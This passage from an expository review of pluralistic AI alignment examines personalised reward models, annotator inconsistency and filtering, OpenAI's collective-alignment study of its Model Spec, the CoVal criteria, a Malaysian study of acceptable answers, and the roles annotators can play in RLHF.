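If the developer keeps the names, identity is no longer hidden context and the reward model can predict each annotator's choices separately. One way is to give each annotator an embedding, a short list of numbers that the network receives along with the text, much like the personal code in GRID. Another is to learn a few scoring functions that everyone shares and estimate how much each annotator cares about each of them. Researchers call this a low-rank model because a few weights describe each person:

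reward for a person = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

Suppose the first score measures brevity and the second measures warmth. One answer scores 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth, and another scores 1 and 4. A person who gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and warmth 0.2 values the answers at 2.6 and 1.6, so they prefer the brief one. Someone with the opposite weights values them at 1.4 and 3.4 and prefers the warm one.

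The most useful test is on held-out annotators, whose choices played no part in training the shared functions. The method estimates a new person's weights from a few of their choices, then predicts the rest. Two studies report some of the best results. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns starting weights that need only a small adjustment for each new person, and emphasizes people who are hard to predict during training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) estimate a range of possible tastes for each person, which is wider if the person has made few choices or varied ones.

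| Study and data | Pooled model | Annotator-specific model |
|---|---|---|
| *One Adapts to Any*, PRISM | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| *One Adapts to Any*, summaries of Reddit posts | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Lee and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Lee and colleagues, simulated preferences | 90.5% | 95.1% |

The two studies used different base models, so their scores are not comparable. On real people, knowing who is choosing adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. Part of even this small gain in *One Adapts to Any* comes from the base model, because its best version used a newer one than most of the methods it was compared with. With the older base model, it scored 64.9% on PRISM and 69.5% on the summaries.

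The small gain on PRISM may reflect a lack of data, since its users had only about six conversations each. Lee and colleagues did reduce the typical gap there between the model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions came true, from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

Earlier methods did worse. In the tests in *One Adapts to Any*, LoRe, a low-rank method from 2025, scored 63.1% on held-out PRISM users, below the pooled model, and 68.8% on the summaries. Its original results had looked far better, but Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred answer by its punctuation. Once they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

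A gain over the pooled model does not prove that the personal weights matter, because a new method may also improve the shared part of the model. As a stricter check, Eldagla and colleagues predicted one person's choices with another person's weights. On the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, the swap made almost no difference.

Some differences between annotators are stable enough to learn. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used people's explanations as well as their labels, and could model how individual annotators judge pairs of sentences. It had hundreds of annotations from each person, but only four people in each of its two datasets.

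### A common core, and norms that should not be personalised

People can share a scoring function and still want opposite things from it, so the shared functions don't necessarily represent shared preferences. How much people seem to have in common also depends on how the developer describes the scores. In the example above, the two people gave brevity weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and warmth weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so they had no weight in common. If the developer replaces the two scores with their sum and their difference, both people have a weight of 0.5 on the sum, and their weights on the difference are 0.3 and −0.3. The predictions don't change, but the two people now seem to share half of their taste.

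Eldagla and colleagues avoid this problem by studying the reward that the average weights produce, which does not depend on the description. This shared reward's lead of about 3 percentage points over the base model held even for people who were not in its training data. That is decent evidence that people's preferences have something in common, but it is harder to establish what. The researchers compared the shared reward with directions in the network that stand for concepts such as confidence, fluency and formatting, and found weak matches with several. They derived each direction from examples written by a language model, and using a different language model's examples could change the direction. For repetition, the directions from the two sets of examples even pointed partly opposite ways.

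A common core may also consist of shared tastes rather than norms, as GRID's shared part could, and the distinction matters most when a developer decides what to personalise. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are, and found that personalised models predict these ratings better than a consensus does, which makes them useful for studying disagreement. But a chatbot that used each user's own harm ratings as its standard would be most willing to help with sabotage when the user saw nothing wrong with it. One person's indifference does not cancel a norm, because the people it protects are usually not the ones rating the answer.

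A chatbot can give shorter answers to a user who wants them without affecting other users. Information about the Pell Grant is also well suited to personalisation, since poorer students could get it while others skip it. A local custom, such as how formally to address a stranger, might vary by community rather than by individual. Before fitting the weights, the developer has to decide which parts of the reward may vary, because a personal weight captures a tolerance of sabotage in the same way as a liking for brevity.

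### Ratings that do not repeat

Personalisation also assumes that annotators have stable preferences, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not reflect such preferences. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked the same political questions months apart often gave unrelated answers. Some answered without having an opinion, which the researchers call a non-attitude. Other people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

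Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM and PluriHarms, which both use 100-point scales. They searched for pairs of similar items rated by the same annotator, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

These rates probably overstate the instability. The annotator had rated exactly the same answer by the same chatbot to the same prompt in only 44 of the 136 PRISM cases. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, so a careful annotator might well score the two 15 points apart.

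One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87, and later 54, to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They had selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

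Wording also affected the ratings. For the three PluriHarms pairs that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating also fell from 80 to 65 with the new wording, so random error by a few people doesn't fully explain the change.

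Annotators' inconsistency limits how accurately any annotator-specific model can predict their choices. If annotators chose their favoured answer 80% of the time on every pair, they would repeat 68% of their choices in a second round (0.8² + 0.2²), and no model could predict more than 80% of their choices.

### Who disappears when inconsistent annotators are removed

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

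inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings

They then drew samples of five annotators and labeled each prompt by whether the majority rated its harm above 50. Removing the annotators with high ratios changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the other half.

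In an appendix, 17 prompts changed label when the samples came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Some of the change may therefore come from using fewer annotators, regardless of which ones. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how much.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of stability, because it does not use repeated ratings. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about cruelty to animals at 90 each, while another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 as the cruelty gets worse. The first annotator's ratio is zero and the second's is much higher, but the second may be drawing careful distinctions and might give the same five ratings again next week.

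Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people with unusual but real views. It mostly removes more lenient annotators, and leniency may be a considered opinion. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that even ordinary majority voting under-represents some social groups. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers often don't explain their choice to drop or keep annotators who give many unexpected answers.

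Ghafouri and colleagues accept that filtering may discard valid judgments, and that a rating they call a non-attitude could come from unusual values. They leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They found that age, politics, religion and other traits barely predicted an annotator's ratio, so filtering probably does not disproportionately affect any one demographic group, though people with a rare moral view need not belong to any one group.

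Asking people the same question again would be a fairer test than reliability weighting in the style of Dawid and Skene, which penalises people for disagreeing with others. A retest penalises only inconsistency, so someone with a rare but settled view would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 50 cents a rating, repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating job would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

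An annotator who fails a retest may still have a view. One annotator scored a chatbot's agreement with a political statement at 63 and then 85, which the researchers interpreted as a real opinion that had not yet settled. Passing a retest, in turn, doesn't show that an annotator understands the question as others do. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting, while others take it to mean informative, will answer consistently, and the developer will discover the difference only by asking annotators what the word meant to them.

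## Public input on chatbot behaviour: one best answer or several acceptable ones

In 2025 OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people to rank chatbot answers and explain their rankings, partly to find out whether the public agrees with the rules it writes for its models. A smaller study in Malaysia asked people which answers are acceptable rather than which is best.

### Comparing the public's choices with a company's rules

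OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared these rules with the views of people in 19 countries, about a third of whom were in the United States. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each saw between 5 and 20 invented requests to which people might reasonably want different answers. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained the ranking.

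OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves a lot open and that it had earlier trained this model on human preference data. The model may therefore have filled gaps in the rules with popular opinion, which would make the rules look more popular than they are. It would be useful to check this by having the people who wrote the rules rank a sample of the answers.

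OpenAI turned the largest disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that brought the rule-based ranking closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading participants' responses, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported the drafts. The researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

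One adopted change concerned political content, which the October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) allows for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party. A model may write a speech supporting a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The earlier wording, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces, already allowed general persuasion, so the change was closer to a clarification than a new permission.

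According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI turned down two other changes that had substantial support among participants. One was to allow more political content tailored to particular people, where OpenAI cited the risk of mass political targeting. The other was to allow erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said needed more research and product work.

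Someone who sees nothing wrong with one tailored letter may still object to a system that writes millions of them. The participants judged each answer on its own, so their rankings cannot settle whether they would object to such a system. OpenAI reasonably gives this as a reason for caution, but it could also have described the risk to the participants and asked them again.

### From about fifteen criteria to four

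*Collective alignment* focused on preferences that participants shared. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same participants but also includes their conflicting preferences. After ranking the answers to a request, each person rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this). People could also write and rate their own criteria, which no other participant saw. After language models filtered out unclear and irrelevant entries, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 requests, an average of 15.4 per request.

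One request was about the economic advantages in rural Senegal of polygyny, the practice of a man having several wives. The criteria for answering it conflict. One limits the answer to economic advantages, without moral or religious comment. Under another, the answer should include the Islamic context, and under a third, it should point out men's power over women and the drawbacks for women.

Hitzig and colleagues reduced each full list to a short one, using language models and human review:

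1. Rewrite every criterion as something the answer should do. A negative rating for praising or condemning polygyny becomes a positive rating for a neutral tone.
2. Merge criteria that express the same idea and adjust their ratings.
3. Choose up to four criteria with the highest average ratings that neither conflict with nor repeat one another.

About 95% of requests ended up with four criteria. For the request about polygyny, the answer should:

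- keep a culturally sensitive, neutral tone, without praise or condemnation
- give factual economic advantages, with sources
- mention how polygyny affects gender equality
- use simple analogies to explain the economics

This list is coherent because it favours some views over others. It includes gender equality, which anyone who wanted only the economics would have left out, and it omits the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short lists often reflect the biases of the dominant views among the participants.

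The list also mixes possible norms with tastes. Many people would fault a chatbot for condemning Senegalese families, but hardly anyone would for explaining the economics without an analogy. A score based on the short list counts every criterion equally. Another request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Its four criteria include not encouraging advertisements for men only and mentioning the business advantages of women in leadership. An answer that encouraged such advertisements but met the other three criteria would score 75%, the same as one that left out only the business advantages.

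A score based on the full list does use the ratings. Each criterion that an answer meets contributes:

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The total is then divided by the highest achievable score. One person's strong support can count for almost as much as moderate support from 16 people. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12, while one that a single person wrote and rated at 10 contributes 10. Opposite ratings cancel out, as opposite choices do in a pooled reward model.

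### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the requests. For each request, a language model rewrote the answer that the crowd had ranked highest, once to meet more of the criteria and once to be more helpful and clear in general. Then 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, ranked the original and the two rewrites.

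The version with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This held for both lists and for old and new participants. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings into a crowd ranking for each request. The full list ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd ranking, and the short list 76%.

The crowd is easier to predict than its members because averaging hides their disagreements. If every pair of answers split people 70 to 30, a score that ranked 75% of pairs as the majority did would match 60% of individual choices (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). A score that ranked every pair as the majority did would match 70%, the highest possible.

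The short list did as well as the full one, which suggests that leaving out the conflicts did little harm. But a minority's criteria have little effect on an average ranking, so this test would hardly show any harm from losing them.

The scores matched the crowd less well on the original answers, at 0.61 for the full list and 0.58 for the short one. This is surprising because participants could see those answers while rating the criteria, and because the answers varied more in score, which should have made them easier to order. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two tests are hard to compare. The later result may be higher partly because one of the three versions was written to meet the criteria, and people may have liked it for being fuller.

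Written criteria still have an advantage over a bare score, because people can dispute them one at a time. For a parent who wanted to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", under the short list, the chatbot should avoid personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A developer can see that these two criteria may conflict and decide which should take priority.

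### Several acceptable answers in Malaysia

The study *Hidden Consensus* tested whether keeping only the best answer loses others that people would also accept. Its 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions, including religion, language, work and privacy. Each prompt had three answers, and three randomly assigned participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. They could accept all or none.

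On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of the three judges. Keeping only the best answer to each of these prompts would discard at least one other that most judges accepted. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted an answer with practical advice about corporate life, and two of them also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and the way private companies communicate.

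Sometimes a chatbot can avoid the choice by explaining both positions in one answer. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each judge had accepted answers at random at that rate, an answer would have won a majority 72% of the time (3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³), and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with a majority. The result therefore shows that the participants were fairly easy to satisfy, but not that they agreed about which answers were acceptable. All three judges accepted the same two or more answers on 23 prompts, and chance alone would produce about 20 such prompts.

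Having only three judges also makes ties common, and 44 prompts had no single winner. *Hidden Consensus* reports that answer A won on 57 prompts and answer C on only 14, although participants accepted A 212 times and C 193 times. It treats this contrast as a distortion caused by keeping only the winner. But if ties went to the earlier letter, A would win on about 56 prompts and C on about 19 even if acceptances were random, so much of the contrast may come from how the analysis broke ties.

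Two accepted answers may express the same point of view. The researchers asked three language models to agree, disagree or take a balanced position, but on sensitive prompts all three sometimes gave cautious replies. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of the lost answers expressed a distinct view, though the study gives only a few examples.

Twenty people cannot represent Malaysia, and *Hidden Consensus* does not claim that they do. Random assignment also meant that three people from the peninsula might judge a prompt about a dialect from Sabah, on Borneo. *Hidden Consensus* argues that the true figure is probably above 79%, because outsiders would miss answers that make sense locally. But outsiders could also accept an answer that people from Sabah would find insulting, which would make the figure too high.

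### Asking for a limit instead of a favourite

Despite these weaknesses, asking people what is acceptable shows the limits of a norm better than asking what is best, because a norm often permits several acts. The drivers on the three-lane road could disagree about which lane is best and still agree that all three are allowed.

A ranking does not record where the limit is. Someone who ranks four answers may find all of them acceptable, or only the top three, two or one, or none, so five different limits fit the same ranking. In this invented example, three people judge answers A, B and C:

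| | Ranking, best first | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aisha | A, B, C | A and B |
| Ben | B, A, C | A and B |
| Mei | A, B, C | A |

Aisha and Ben agree on which answers are acceptable, though they have different favourites. Mei ranks the answers exactly as Aisha does but disagrees with her about whether a chatbot may give answer B. A pooled reward model, which orders answers by their Borda count, would learn only from the rankings, so Ben would appear to be the one who disagrees.

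Rating scales can also hide where people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) collected five-point ratings from 1,095 people and found that raters of the same answer disagreed in 85.3% of cases. But that figure counts a 4 and a 5 for helpfulness as a disagreement, even if both raters would be happy with the answer.

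Asking people which answers are acceptable also has problems. The most demanding Malaysian participant accepted an average of 1.33 answers per prompt and the most lenient 2.69, so people differ in how strict they are, as driving examiners do. A list of acceptable answers also doesn't tell a chatbot which one to give. A developer could first exclude the unacceptable answers and then choose among the rest according to each user's taste.

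The word "acceptable" is also ambiguous. The introduction to the Malaysian task asked whether an answer was acceptable "to you", while the rating instructions asked whether it was acceptable in the Malaysian context. Someone might personally accept a joke about religion but expect most Malaysians to object to it. On Bicchieri's account, norms depend on what people believe others expect, so researchers studying norms should ask the two questions separately.

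### Three roles for annotators

A developer that knows what people find acceptable still has to decide whether their judgment is binding. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne argues that this depends on the annotators' role. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide how the system behaves.

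OpenAI's 2022 language model InstructGPT is an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When selecting annotators, they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An annotator in this role who departs from the designers' view has made a mistake, which the designers can overrule. The same applies to annotators who label hate speech under a company's detailed guidelines.

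Coyne's example of treating annotators' judgments as evidence is a 2022 Anthropic project, which let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The project did not select them for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. How to treat disagreement depends on what the judgments are evidence of. If two annotators disagree about whether a dose of a drug is safe, at least one is wrong, and it makes sense to give more weight to the one with medical training. If their judgments are evidence of what a community thinks, the split shows how opinion is divided, and Coyne recommends keeping the percentages. A two-to-one vote among Malaysian judges would then count as weaker support than a unanimous one, instead of both becoming "acceptable".

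Jury learning is an example of authority. A developer chooses which groups should sit on a jury and in what proportions (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Alignment*). The system selects matching annotators from its data, predicts how each would rate an online comment, and averages the predictions. It then repeats this with other matching annotators and uses the median verdict. In a test where people chose their own juries, 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic differed from an ordinary classifier's. Decisions on topics such as racism and mental illness were the most likely to change, while those on weddings or racial slurs were among the least likely.

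If annotators have the authority to decide, their vote can settle a disagreement without showing that the losing side was wrong. That suits dilemmas like those in ValuePrism, where both options are reasonable. But the result depends on which annotators are on the jury. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to let them decide. A developer who picks jurors for their likely verdict is still making the decision.

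The participants in OpenAI's study mostly provided evidence about public opinion. They had no authority over the Model Spec, since OpenAI could refuse changes that many of them wanted, as it openly acknowledged in its report. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, which suggests the participants had more power than they did. Coyne warns that such a mismatch can make a company seem to have handed over responsibility for harm when it has kept most of that responsibility.

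Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. For the request about polygyny, economists could provide evidence on whether the claimed advantages are real, and trained annotators could check the answer against company policy. If OpenAI wanted the public to decide whether the answer must mention gender equality, it would need to convene a representative panel and commit to following its vote. The person who asked could decide whether the answer uses analogies.
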